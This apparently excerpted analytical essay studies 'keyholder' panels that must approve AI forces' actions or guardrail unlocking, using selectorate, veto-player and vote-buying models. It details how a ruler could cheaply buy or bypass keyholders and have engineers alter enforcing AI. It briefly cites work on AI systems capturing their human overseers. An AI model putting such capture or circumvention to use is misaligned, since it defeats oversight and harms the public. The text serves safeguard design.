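The prices calculated so far for the keyholders' loyalty assume that they are the ruler's winning coalition, so he falls if he loses them. But most proposed schemes only let keyholders block an action, so whether he must keep them content depends on how a refusal would affect him.

### Control of the office and control of an action

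In their 2002 model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the leader sole control of policy. Her supporters decide only whether to back her or the challenger, not how she spends the budget. To remove her, the challenger must both leave her with fewer than W loyal supporters and gather at least W of his own. She stays if her supporters desert her without uniting behind a successor, so their power over her comes from being able to replace her.

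A rule that requires broad agreement on a successor therefore protects the leader. If seven of nine people must agree on a successor, she needs to keep only three of them loyal, because a challenger can then gather at most six. In the model, with private goods only, a budget of $100 million and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping those three loyal costs her $6.1 million a year in total. When five of the nine are enough to replace her, keeping enough supporters costs $20.0 million a year.

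Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a leader who falls as soon as she has too few supporters, whether or not a successor is ready. They conjecture that she would recruit more people than she needs. If she needs five supporters and recruits seven, a rival would have to win over three of them instead of one.

A keyholder's power looks more like that of a "veto player", a term from another branch of political science. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the term for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Parliament alone can change a law in Greece, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the President must all agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the President.

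A panel that decides by majority, such as one that needs four approvals out of seven, is a veto player as a body. None of its members is a veto player alone, because no single member's approval is necessary. If three of the seven would never approve, each of the other four becomes necessary and has a veto.

A leader may need to keep a supporter who has no veto. For example, a dictator might depend on a general whose troops could install a rival, but still raise taxes or sign a treaty without asking him. If the general objects, he can change sides afterwards, but he has no power to block the decision.

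A veto does not make its holder a supporter the leader must keep. When right-wing opponents of the French President François Mitterrand controlled parliament, their government tried to legislate by ordinance, which required his signature. He refused to sign. As Tsebelis recounts, the majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. His refusal delayed the government, but it stayed in office.

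Those who hold a veto are often also supporters the ruler must keep. For example, parties that join a governing coalition typically gain a veto over policy, according to the Cambridge University Press chapter *Veto Players*. If one of them leaves, the government may also lose its majority. But the government must keep such a party because of its votes in parliament, not because of its veto.

This difference affects how much a ruler would pay. He has to match a rival's bid for a supporter who could help replace him, and the rival can offer the whole budget. He would pay a keyholder who can only block an action no more than the action is worth to him, and no more than the extra cost of getting the same result another way. If an operation is worth $30 million to him and he could carry it out without the keyholders for an extra $2 million, the most they can get between them is $2 million.

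Keyholders might ask for changes to the operation instead of money. Tsebelis describes how French parliamentary majorities copied the Constitutional Court's exact wording into some laws so that the Court would not strike them down.

### Four tests of membership

Four questions help show how close a keyholder comes to being a member of the winning coalition. They are inferences from the removal rule and the definition of a veto player, and neither theory lists them.

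How much a ruler needs the keyholders' support depends most on whether a refusal endangers his hold on office. In selectorate theory, a leader has to satisfy her coalition because she loses office if she does not. A ruler who wants autonomous drones to strike a foreign target may lose only the strike if the keyholders refuse. He might offer them money to change their minds, but he could also leave them dissatisfied for years.

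The removal rule requires a successor, so it also matters whether keyholders can transfer control to a rival or only block action. An AI army might obey whoever holds certain cryptographic credentials. If any five keyholders could issue those credentials to someone else, they could in effect choose the ruler. If they could only withhold approval, they could keep the army idle, but the ruler would stay in office until someone removed him. Keeping the army idle may be enough if a rival is ready, since a few battalions have carried out coups while other forces stayed in their barracks.

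Designers might reasonably refuse to give keyholders the power to transfer control. Five people who could hand an army to someone else would have great leverage over a tyrant, but a plotter could also bribe them and turn the army against an elected government.

A keyholder's leverage also depends on whether the ruler must keep renewing her consent. Supporters in the selectorate model choose again in every round, so the leader has to keep satisfying them, but a keyholder whose approval is permanent has leverage only until she gives it.

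Lastly, W counts only the people a leader cannot do without, so it excludes a keyholder if the ruler can act without the AI or go around the keyholder. Mitterrand's opponents had another way to pass their laws. A ruler might likewise have human soldiers, an AI system outside the scheme, or a legal adviser willing to describe a military operation as a police exercise.

### Three designs

The table applies these questions to three imaginary designs. In the first, the AI police and army lose their authority to act unless keyholders renew it every month. In the second, only listed acts, such as the use of force within the country, need keyholders' approval. In the third, keyholders decide once whether to unlock an AI system's guardrails.

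| Question | Monthly renewal | Listed acts | One-time unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a refusal endanger the ruler's hold on office? | Yes, if he depends on these forces | Only if he needs a listed act to survive | Rarely, because he keeps the power he already has |
| Can keyholders transfer control to a rival? | Only if they can also reassign command | No | No |
| Must he renew their consent? | Every month | Each time he wants a listed act | No |
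| How could he go around them? | Human forces or other AI systems | Unlisted acts with a similar effect | Another system without guardrails |

Monthly renewal comes closest to making keyholders members of the ruler's winning coalition. A ruler who has replaced most of his soldiers and police with AI would need the keyholders' consent every month, and he would lose his means of coercion within a month if they refused. He could then lose office if his opponents were strong enough to remove him once the AI forces stopped.

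Even so, the keyholders might renew the army's authority despite serious abuses at home, because letting all of it lapse could leave the country open to attack. The ruler could encourage this by keeping foreign threats in the news. Separate renewals for the police and for air defence would make refusing easier, but each refusal would take less power from the ruler.

A keyholder who turns against the ruler the day after a renewal has to wait almost a month to act. If he finds out in that time, he can replace her or assemble forces that need no approval.

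Frequent renewal does not by itself make loyalty expensive either. Suppose the five keyholders in the earlier example, drawn from a pool of 50, could also install a rival. If each month were a separate round, the rival could commit only one month's budget, about $8.3 million, before he was free to choose his own favourites. By the basic formula, the ruler could then keep all five loyal for about $1 million a year, compared with $11 million when a round lasts a year. A rival with enough savings to pay a year's reward in advance would remove most of the ruler's advantage.

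A secure ruler may not depend on keyholders whose approval he needs only for certain listed acts. If he has just won an election and faces no unrest, he does not need to use force at home, so their refusal to allow it does not threaten him. In an uprising, the same refusal might bring him down, and for a few days he would depend on them as much as on any coalition. A prudent ruler would therefore try to win them over before a crisis.

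The ruler might also prevent the crisis. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which reduced it. If the keyholders' veto covered armed force but not surveillance, a ruler could use AI to identify organisers early and send human police to arrest them. He would then have little need for the keyholders' approval.

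Keyholders who decide on a one-time unlocking are the furthest from membership in the winning coalition. They can deny a ruler new power, but he usually already holds office without it. Once they approve the unlocking, he no longer needs them, so they may not trust him to reward them later. Restoring the guardrails would not help much if he had already copied the unlocked system. Even without belonging to the coalition, they could make the most consequential decision of the three, because an unlocked system might help the ruler escape every other check.

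### What happens after a refusal

A veto protects the status quo, so its effect depends on what the status quo is. Tsebelis gives the example of a country where last year's budget stays in force if the legislature fails to pass a new one. Blocking a new budget there preserves the old spending. If spending stopped without a new budget, blocking one could shut down the government.

Economists sometimes call the outcome if no agreement is reached the "reversion point". A review published by the Independent Institute criticises Tsebelis's later book for neglecting the term's role in a 1978 model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. In their model, someone who controls the proposals can get more when the reversion point is worse for the voters.

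The monthly renewal scheme with seven keyholders could follow either of two rules. The AI police could stop unless four keyholders approve, or continue unless four vote to stop them. With all seven seats filled, the ruler needs four keyholders on his side under either rule. If two seats are empty, he needs four of the remaining five to approve under the first rule. Under the second, he needs only two of the five to refuse to vote for a stop, because the other three cannot reach four votes.

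Dismissals, illness and delayed appointments therefore help a ruler when the default is to continue and hurt him when it is to stop. He would also have to persuade fewer people to take a visible stand if the default were to continue. A frightened or undecided official who stays away from a vote to stop the police helps him, whereas he would need her signature if the police stopped by default.

The default can even turn the ruler into the veto player. Suppose an American law gave an AI force permanent authority. To end that authority through legislation, the House and Senate would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. If the authority instead expired every year, either chamber could end it by declining to renew it. Congress would have much more power over the President in the second case, even with the same people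 and preferences.

A default to stop could halt a lawful rescue or leave a missile attack unanswered when keyholders are missing, and an enemy might try to trigger it by killing just enough of them or jamming their communications. The case for stopping is stronger when the force would be used against the ruler's own population, because a delay is less likely to lose the country a war and a mistaken approval could help the ruler escape removal.

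### Does AI shrink the winning coalition?

Keyholder schemes are a response to the fear that AI will free rulers from the people they now depend on. von Knebel traces this dependence through the history of democracy. Rulers who needed mass armies found recruitment easier when they extended political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required taxes, and citizens demanded votes in return for paying them. Industrial employers needed educated workers, which made public education more attractive to the people in power.

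Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, and AI that did skilled work would reduce the need for an educated population. Von Knebel suggests that giving people votes could then disadvantage elites without any matching benefit. He doubts that fear of armed citizens explains much of democracy's rise, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. In his account, people gained power mainly because rulers needed their work and military service.

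Carvalho describes a similar change. A feudal lord needed many people, including a steward to manage his estate, a clerk to keep the accounts and a blacksmith. Advanced AI and robots could provide a wealthy elite with the same services without the people, and the elite would then have no material interest in the health or education of the rest of the population. Carvalho treats this as a worst case, which he calls a tail risk.

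*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. Where a state can raise money without taxing its citizens, they take less part in politics, and the state can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

None of this directly amounts to a smaller "winning coalition" in selectorate theory's sense, and von Knebel does not use that term. Soldiers who could side with a rival are plausible members of a coalition, so replacing them with obedient machines may remove members. A strike by workers, by contrast, reduces the ruler's budget but does not put anyone else in office. In a democracy, workers belong to the coalition because of their votes, which they keep when machines take their jobs.

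The argument therefore also requires that AI make it easier for a ruler to cancel elections, rig them or ignore the result. He now needs help from officials and soldiers, who can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that in a dictatorship they can also overthrow the leader. If loyal AI systems did the work of these officials and soldiers, a ruler could ignore the formal rules that still made voters essential. The winning coalition would shrink when he succeeded, which could happen long after the technology arrived or never.

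The group of supporters a ruler needs may not shrink to nobody, however. Von Knebel expects human soldiers to remain in some roles in the near term. He also cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. If so, rulers would still have reason to appease people who could fight back. Someone also has to build and maintain the AI systems, although a small group of specialists might be enough, and AI systems might eventually maintain one another.

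The coalition's membership might change without shrinking. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that new sources of wealth let autocrats bring in new allies and weaken established elites. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads a new commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks people who owe their success to the leader could become an alternative base of support, though he says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

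A ruler who replaced ten generals with ten AI executives would still need ten supporters. But he might be safer, because the executives' fortunes would depend on him, while the generals had troops and reputations of their own. He could also choose keyholders from this new elite. The panel would then look like an outside check, but its members would expect to lose their wealth if he fell.

### Does a keyholder rule enlarge it again?

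Suppose AI has reduced a ruler's winning coalition to zero. If five keyholders drawn from a pool of 50 could transfer his forces to a rival, the coalition would grow to five. In the earlier example with yearly rounds, he would have to spend about $11 million of his $100 million on their loyalty, up from nothing.

The public might receive none of that money, because a ruler who needs so few supporters can satisfy them with private rewards. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a related point about AI systems that might try to capture their human overseers: the smaller the share of people who hold a veto, the less is lost by capturing them. Five keyholders cannot replace the millions of voters, workers and soldiers whose cooperation past rulers needed.

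Most keyholder rules would not go even this far, because they cover only some of the ruler's actions and don't include the power to transfer control. They add a veto player, which can still be valuable. A rule against using AI forces on protesters is meant to prevent the attack, and it succeeds if the keyholders refuse, whether or not the ruler stays in office.

Whether a ruler must keep the keyholders' support depends more on what they want than on how many there are. Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones, because it will accept any change they all accept. For instance, a French President who belongs to the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle to its plans. Seven keyholders who shared the ruler's aims would approve whatever he proposed without a bribe, while one who strongly disagreed with him could block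 a great deal if the rules required her consent.

A veto also has to survive the ruler's attempts to abolish it. If only the law requires the keyholders' approval, he may need the legislature to repeal the requirement or the courts to ignore violations. If the AI systems enforce the requirement, he needs someone who can alter them. A few engineers who can do this could make the keyholders irrelevant, and the ruler would then have more reason to pay the engineers.

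## How does the number of approvals needed change the cost of buying them?

A ruler who cannot bypass his keyholders or abolish their veto may try to buy their approval. Requiring more approvals can leave the cost unchanged or raise it as much as a hundredfold, depending on how he frames his offers and whether anyone bids against him.

### Why twenty keyholders are still few

In the tennis club example, the chair had $1,000 to spend on either favours for her backers or courts worth $20 to each member. Favours were the better offer until she needed 50 backers. As a rough rule, private rewards are the better offer as long as the budget divided by the number of supporters exceeds what the public good is worth to each of them.

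By that measure, panels of 5 and 20 are much alike. Splitting $1,000 would give each member $200 on the smaller panel and $50 on the larger one, and both groups would take the money. A ruler with $100 million a year could give 20 keyholders up to $5 million each, so honest government would be the better offer only if it were worth more than that to each of them every year. Shared among 200,000 soldiers and civil servants, the same budget comes to $500 each, and a working court system may well be worth more than that. But a ruler who needs only the army's senior officers can still buy them, however large the army is.

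In the full model the shift to public goods is gradual, and real policies mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's account of African governments that bought farmers' crops at low fixed prices, then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to the farmers they favoured. A ruler could similarly please a keyholder by putting a research centre in her home region, and it would be hard to prove this was a bribe.

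An equal share of the budget is the most the ruler could pay each keyholder, but he may be able to get their approval for far less.

### Promising money that never falls due

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows how an outsider can buy a committee's decision for almost nothing. Suppose seven keyholders each expect to lose $10 million if an unlawful operation goes ahead, and four approvals are enough. The ruler offers each of them $0.1 million for approving, plus another $10 million if her approval proves pivotal, meaning that the operation would have failed without it. Each keyholder then faces these outcomes, in millions of dollars:

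| How many of the other six approve | She approves | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | +0.1 | 0 |
| Exactly three | +0.1 | 0 |
| Four or more | −9.9 | −10 |

Each keyholder is $0.1 million better off if she approves, whatever the others do, so all seven approve. Only four approvals were needed, so none of the seven was pivotal, and the ruler can keep all his promises by paying just $0.7 million in total. The keyholders together lose almost $70 million.

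A single keyholder with the same views would have cost him just over $10 million, because her decision would always determine the outcome. In this example, the panel is therefore cheaper to buy than one keyholder deciding alone. An informal agreement to refuse would not protect the seven, since each would gain by breaking it. Dal Bó finds that enforceable contracts could protect them, for example by making anyone who approves pay the others.

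Raising the threshold to five or six does not change the cost, because seven approvals are still at least one more than needed. At 7 of 7, every approval is needed, so the ruler has to pay $70.7 million.

Intermediate thresholds become useful when some keyholders refuse all offers. If one of the seven refuses, the ruler can get six approvals. Under 4 of 7 or 5 of 7, he has at least one more than he needs and pays $0.6 million, but under 6 of 7 each of the six is pivotal and he pays $60.6 million. If two refuse, 5 of 7 costs him $50.5 million and he cannot reach 6 of 7. Dal Bó makes the general point about legislatures that if some members never take bribes, a large enough supermajority requirement protects the rest as well as unanimity would.

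He also considers letting a committee switch to unanimity by secret vote before it decides. If any one of the seven keyholders could demand the switch, the ruler would have to compensate all seven, at about $70 million. If the switch needed four votes, the ruler could defeat it and win approval for about $40 million. If it needed all seven, the ruler could defeat it and win approval for about $10 million, by paying one keyholder to vote against the switch. The first version is the strongest, but it would also let any one keyholder block a lawful operation.

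### What the ruler has to see, and what keyholders have to believe

Pivotal offers work only if the ruler can see how the keyholders voted. If he learns only whether the operation was approved, he can promise money for approval, but he has to offer four people just over $10 million each, or about $40 million in total. He pays the same in an open vote if he can make only simple offers, such as a fixed sum for each approval, because a keyholder who might be pivotal wants compensation for her whole loss.

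Morgan and Várdy (2011) find in *On the buyability of voting bodies* that a secret ballot protects much less against a single buyer than against competing ones. They write that voting bodies are "uniquely at risk" when a buyer can tie payments to both individual votes and vote shares, whereas tying payments to votes and the outcome gives him no advantage over tying them to votes alone. This suggests that an AI system should report whether an operation has enough keyholder approvals, but never how many it has.

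Even when a ballot is secret, a buyer can see who took part. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* models a buyer who pays lukewarm opponents to stay home, and finds that a secret ballot increases vote buying and may make an election cheaper to buy. Paying keyholders to stay away would help a ruler only if the AI police keep operating by default.

The keyholders must also believe that the ruler would pay what he offers. He expects to pay $0.7 million, but he would owe $40.4 million if exactly four approved, so he has to seem able and willing to pay that much. Dal Bó assumes that the ruler can commit himself to paying, perhaps because the ruler wants a reputation for keeping promises.

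The ruler also risks exposure each time he approaches a keyholder. If each keyholder had an independent 10% chance of reporting him, approaching four would give a 34% chance of exposure and approaching seven a 52% chance. Buying every keyholder may therefore be the worse plan even if it costs less.

### Simple offers can be cheap too

A ruler can exploit the same weakness without making payment depend on whether a vote is pivotal. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies committees in which each member knows how much they would lose but not how much the others would. The buyer announces a fixed payment for each favourable vote and wants to be certain of winning.

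Suppose each keyholder's loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $20 million. To be sure of winning over four particular keyholders, the ruler would have to offer each $20 million, or $80 million in total. Making an offer to all seven is much cheaper, because each then knows that her own vote probably won't change the outcome.

The keyholders are hardest to buy when those who would lose less than about $11.4 million approve and the others refuse. The chance that any one keyholder's vote decides the outcome is then 29%, so a keyholder exactly at the dividing line expects to lose 29% of $11.4 million, or about $3.4 million, by approving. If the ruler offers each keyholder slightly more than that, she approves, and so would a keyholder at any other dividing line. All seven therefore approve, and he pays about $23.5 million in total.

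With this spread of losses, the total cost is the largest possible loss multiplied by the threshold *m* and by the probability that exactly *m* of the *n* keyholders approve when each approves with probability *m/n*. Unanimity is an exception, because every vote is pivotal and the ruler has to offer each keyholder as much as the largest possible loss. The table compares these costs with the earlier ones, in millions of dollars.

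| Approval threshold | Pivotal offers, each loss is 10 | Simple offers, each loss is 10 | Simple offers, losses private, from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.7 | 40 | 23.5 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.7 | 50 | 31.9 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.7 | 60 | 47.6 |
| 7 of 7 | 70.7 | 70 | 140 |

A larger panel with the same proportional threshold gives less protection than its size suggests. Requiring 8 approvals from 14 keyholders instead of 4 from 7 raises the private-loss cost by only 44%, to $33.8 million. Louis-Sidois and Musolff argue that company directors who expect a decision to pass anyway may support the chief executive in return for small favours.

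Legislatures offer some indirect evidence. Gordon Tullock asked in the 1970s why there was so little money in American politics when the policies at stake were so valuable, and Dal Bó suggests that the low cost of influencing committees may be part of the answer. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue instead that campaign contributions are a form of political participation and consumption rather than a way of buying policy. If they are right, the small sums are a poor guide to what a vote would cost.

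### Keyholders who mind the act of approving

So far we have assumed that the keyholders care only about whether the operation happens. Some might also hate to be on record as approving it, or fear that a court would later punish everyone who did. Suppose each of them would need $5 million to make up for this, whether or not the operation happens.

The token payment of $0.1 million is then too small, because a keyholder bears the $5 million cost of approving even when her approval makes no difference. The ruler has to pay all seven at least that much. His total rises from $0.7 million to $35.7 million under 4 of 7, and it rises to $105.7 million under 7 of 7. If approving cost each keyholder more than about $13 million, he would spend less under 4 of 7 by buying only four keyholders and compensating each for both losses.

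Personal responsibility therefore protects a panel even when everyone expects the operation to pass. But it may conflict with secret voting, because courts and the public can punish individuals only if they can find out who approved. If secrecy removed the risk of punishment entirely, the ruler would pay about $40 million under 4 of 7. He would pay more in an open vote if approving cost each keyholder over $5.7 million.

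Dal Bó's analysis favours secrecy more strongly, because he assumes that the public would replace the whole committee if it couldn't tell which members were corrupt. He recommends secret votes unless individual accountability is strong and the people judging the voters are well informed. Open votes let the public remove corrupt members and keep honest ones.

### Why a high threshold for removal protects the ruler

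Requiring more approvals has the opposite effect when the panel is deciding whether to replace the ruler. If W of S people must agree on a successor, the ruler needs S − W + 1 of them to stay loyal, so he has fewer people to satisfy as W rises, as in the nine-person example.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this changes the price once W is above (S + 1)/2. The challenger has to divide his budget among W people, while the ruler pays only k = S − W + 1. A defector also knows that the next ruler will keep only k people. With private goods alone, the same comparison of staying and defecting gives

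**m = (k/W) × (1 − δ)R / (1 − δk/S).**

The figures below are for seven people, a yearly budget of $100 million and a discount factor of 0.9.

| People who must agree on a successor (W) | People the ruler must keep | Total cost per year | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $20.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 5 | 3 | $9.8 million | $3.3 million |
| 6 | 2 | $4.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 7 | 1 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |

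If removing a ruler takes a unanimous vote, the ruler needs only one supporter, and keeping that supporter costs less than a twelfth as much as keeping four. The public also loses, because a ruler who depends on fewer people relies more on private rewards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues speculate that this is why such supermajority systems are rare.

A panel that could both approve operations and transfer command of the AI forces would need a separate threshold for each decision. If both required six of seven approvals, any two keyholders could stop an operation, but they could also keep a tyrant in place by refusing to approve a transfer of command.

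### When someone pays keyholders to refuse

In Dal Bó's model, no one bids against the ruler. Opponents of an operation might also offer keyholders money, or protection and a respectable job afterwards. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model two buyers who want opposite results, and always give the losing side a last chance to win votes back. They conclude that buying more votes than necessary is often cheaper than buying a bare majority.

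Suppose the ruler needs approval from four of seven keyholders, none of whom has strong views, and his opponents would spend up to $60 million to stop him. If he buys exactly four approvals, his opponents need to win back only one, so he has to pay $60 million to each of the four, or $240 million in total. If he buys all seven, his opponents have to win back four, so he needs to pay only $15 million to each keyholder, or $105 million in total.

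When opponents compete for the keyholders, each additional approval required is costly. Under 5 of 7, opponents need to win back three people and the ruler must spend $140 million. Under 6 of 7 he must spend $210 million, and under 7 of 7, where one defection is enough to stop him, $420 million. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority was incorrect, but the figures here don't depend on that condition, because they come from comparing the possible coalition sizes directly.

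In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider 2019), students in Zurich played the two buyers and a computer played seven legislators, who voted for whichever side gave them more. When the legislators were almost neutral, raising the value of victory to the second buyer from 12 to 60 points should, in theory, have raised the first buyer's offers from 25 to 109. Average offers rose from 69 to 126. When it took 19.5 points to overcome each legislator's reluctance, the same change should have raised offers from 128 to 238, but they fell from 149 to 141. About a third of the first buyers in the most expensive case offered nothing. The theory predicted the direction of the changes better than the exact prices, and real buyers may give up when approval becomes expensive.

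Critics of the model object that neither side is guaranteed the last move. When Fehrler and Schneider made both buyers bid at once, the buyer who would otherwise have bid first won the most expensive case 78% of the time, up from 49%. A ruler's opponents would similarly lose the advantage of moving last if an operation began as soon as the final approval arrived.

Other interested parties would also have to know about the attempt to buy approvals. Dal Bó notes that they may not realise anyone has approached a committee, and a ruler planning a secret operation would have every reason to hide the approach. Morgan and Várdy find that when buyers compete, larger voting bodies may be easier to buy than smaller ones. A foreign enemy who wanted to stop a lawful operation would have to buy four refusals if four of seven keyholders had to approve it, but only one if all seven did.

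### What great wealth would change

In selectorate theory, the price of loyalty rises with the ruler's budget because a rival could take over that budget. A keyholder who can only approve or refuse can't give a rival control of the budget. Unless opponents are also bidding for her decision, the price of her approval depends on how reluctant she is to give it.

*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) finds that lobbyists pay most to legislators who are slightly opposed to a change, rather than to its strong supporters or opponents. A ruler buying keyholders' approvals would likewise start with the mildest objectors. Suppose the seven keyholders would lose $1 million, $3 million, $6 million, $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $100 million by approving. With simple offers that just cover each loss, 4 approvals cost him about $20 million, 5 cost $40 million, and all 7 cost $180 million.

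Buying four approvals for $20 million would take a fifth of the budget of a ruler with $100 million a year. That is close to the $20.6 million a year he would need to keep four of seven people loyal if they could replace him. If AI raised his annual budget to $10 billion, keeping those four people loyal would cost about $2.06 billion a year, still about a fifth of his budget, while the four approvals would still cost $20 million, or 0.2% of it.

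When opponents are paying keyholders to refuse, the price of an approval depends on how much those opponents can spend. AI would therefore make it easier for a ruler to buy approvals if it enriched only him, but might not if it enriched his opponents equally.

The price also depends on how wealthy the keyholders already are. Someone with $1 million might accept only a bribe that doubled her fortune. If AI had already made her ten times richer, that bribe would have to be $10 million.

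A ruler with almost unlimited money and a chance of permanent power could afford any of these prices. The threshold would then matter mainly because it determines how many keyholders must be impossible to bribe in order to stop him. If each of seven keyholders had an independent 20% chance of being impossible to bribe, the panel would have enough of them to block him 3% of the time if he needed four approvals, 15% if he needed five, 42% if he needed six and 79% if he needed all seven. A ruler who appointed the panel himself would try to leave such people out.

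## Would keyholders believe the ruler's promises?

A ruler who can afford what a keyholder demands still has to convince her that he will pay it. Selectorate theory assumes that supporters trust their leader to keep paying them because he will need them again. But once a keyholder has permanently removed a safeguard, the ruler may never need her again.

### Selling a safeguard once

In the earlier example, the ruler has $100 million a year and pays five keyholders, drawn from a pool of nine, $4 million a year each to stay loyal. Over time, those payments are worth $40 million to each keyholder. Now he asks them to unlock an AI system that would let him rule without them. A keyholder who expects her payments to stop afterwards would want the $40 million at once. The five together would want $200 million, twice his annual revenue.

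A larger pool lowers the cost of the buyout, but never below one year's budget. Dividing the yearly price of loyalty by 1 − δ gives a total of R/(1 − δW/S), which is $110 million for a pool of 50 and $101 million for a pool of 500. The ruler could save up or borrow the money, but a lender would also have to trust him to repay the debt after he had become too powerful to sue.

Suppose permanent power is worth $1 billion to the ruler. He and the five keyholders would all gain if he paid them $60 million each, but he has only $100 million to hand over. He would have to promise the other $200 million, and it would fall due when the keyholders had nothing left to withhold.

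These sums apply to keyholders whose loyalty the ruler already has to buy. A keyholder who can only veto an action has no such income to lose, so she might accept less, but she too would have to consider whether the ruler would ever deliver the promised reward.

That doubt weakens the scheme in which the ruler promises $10 million to any keyholder whose approval is pivotal. If the approval permanently unlocks an AI system, he would owe the money just after he stopped needing anyone. A keyholder who thinks she may be pivotal would then do better to refuse. But one who is sure that at least four others will approve would still take the $0.1 million token payment, so the scheme can succeed if everyone expects it to.

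### Bargains without an enforcer

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the stronger position. Daron Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that politics often fails to work this way because the state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. A ruler therefore cannot credibly promise not to use his power later. Citizens cannot credibly promise to pay a ruler for stepping down either, because once he has given up power he cannot make them pay.

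In the laboratory experiment *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, which supports the central prediction. This held even when only some players could make commitments. Here, the group that benefits from a bargain is the ruler and the keyholders he is bribing, so the public is safer if members of that group cannot trust one another.

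Rulers do sometimes keep their promises. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to win power and then to defend it against challengers, who arrive at random. If he cheats the captains, they can stop fighting for him, though they cannot sue. If he can cheat one captain without the others finding out, he loses only that captain's help, so he can credibly recruit only a small force. He does better if the captains meet in a court and talk to one another, because he may then lose all of them if he cheats one. Myerson concludes that even an autocrat benefits from having a court that could remove him.

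The court has this effect only while the leader expects more challenges. Rearranging Myerson's condition shows that the most he can credibly promise his captains each year is Rλp/(r + λ). Here R is his budget, λ is the average number of challenges a year, p is his chance of beating a challenger with the captains' help, and r is the rate at which he discounts future income. The formula assumes that he loses to the next challenger without the captains. The figures below use a budget of $100 million, a 90% chance of winning and a discount rate of 10%.

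| Average time between challenges | Most he can credibly promise per year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $75.0 million |
| 10 years | $45.0 million |
| 100 years | $8.2 million |
| No challenges | $0 |

Dictators have usually had reason to fear challengers. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. An AI system that could defeat every challenger would move a ruler to the bottom row of the table, and keyholders who unlocked it would remove his reason to pay them. He might still pay if he needed other people, such as the engineers who maintained the system, and they were watching how he treated his helpers.

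### Would they be next?

A ruler may want some of his supporters to help him remove others, and those who help have to consider who will be removed next. Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel the rest, who permanently lose their say. The remaining members then divide the benefits according to their power, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel someone later. A group is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both strong enough to take over and itself self-enforcing.

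When the members have nearly equal power, the self-enforcing groups have 1, 3, 7, 15 members and so on, each size one less than a power of two. A pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member can expel the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would then be expelled herself, so she refuses to take part. A group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and form a stable group.

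A group of five keyholders who shared power in this way would shrink to three. Any three have a majority, so they could expel the other two, and they would then be safe from each other. In the model, the three weakest would combine, because each gets a larger share with weak partners than with strong ones. A group of seven would hold together, because expelling anyone would take at least four people, and a group of four, five or six would itself break up. If one of the seven retired, however, the remaining six could shrink to three.

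Members of a legal panel usually cannot expel one another, and the stable sizes depend on the share of power an expulsion requires, so this is not a reason to prefer panels of seven. If an expulsion took at least three-quarters of the group's power, for example, a group of five would be stable, because expelling one member would take the other four, who would then shrink to three.

The reasoning applies more directly to a ruler and the keyholders he depends on. Suppose he and two keyholders have nearly equal power, so that the three form a stable group. If an unlocked AI system tripled his power, he would have three-fifths of the total and could expel them both. Keyholders who saw this coming would refuse to unlock the system, whatever he promised. But the model assumes that everyone looks this far ahead, and real insiders sometimes help a leader who later turns on them.

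### Money up front

The ruler's simplest answer to doubts about his promises is to pay first. He then has to trust the keyholders, who could take the money and still refuse, or report him. A third party could instead hold the money and release it once the approval went through.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a related use of escrow between countries. One option they discuss for convincing rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them is for it to deposit assets that it would forfeit if it did. The difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the penalty has to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise after the country has become far stronger, and by then a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial.

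Money held for keyholders avoids part of this difficulty, because it has already left the ruler's hands and does not have to deter him from anything. But an account abroad is safe only if he cannot pressure the bank or its government. He may also be able to reach the keyholder, and might harm her because she is a witness. If she moved her family abroad before the vote, she might reveal the plot.

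A record of generosity would not reassure a keyholder much. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to make sacrifices as gestures of goodwill, since it wants to avoid trouble until it has the advantage. A ruler who plans to cheat his keyholders would likewise be generous until they had voted. Even a sincere ruler might change once he had overwhelming power, or someone else might replace him.

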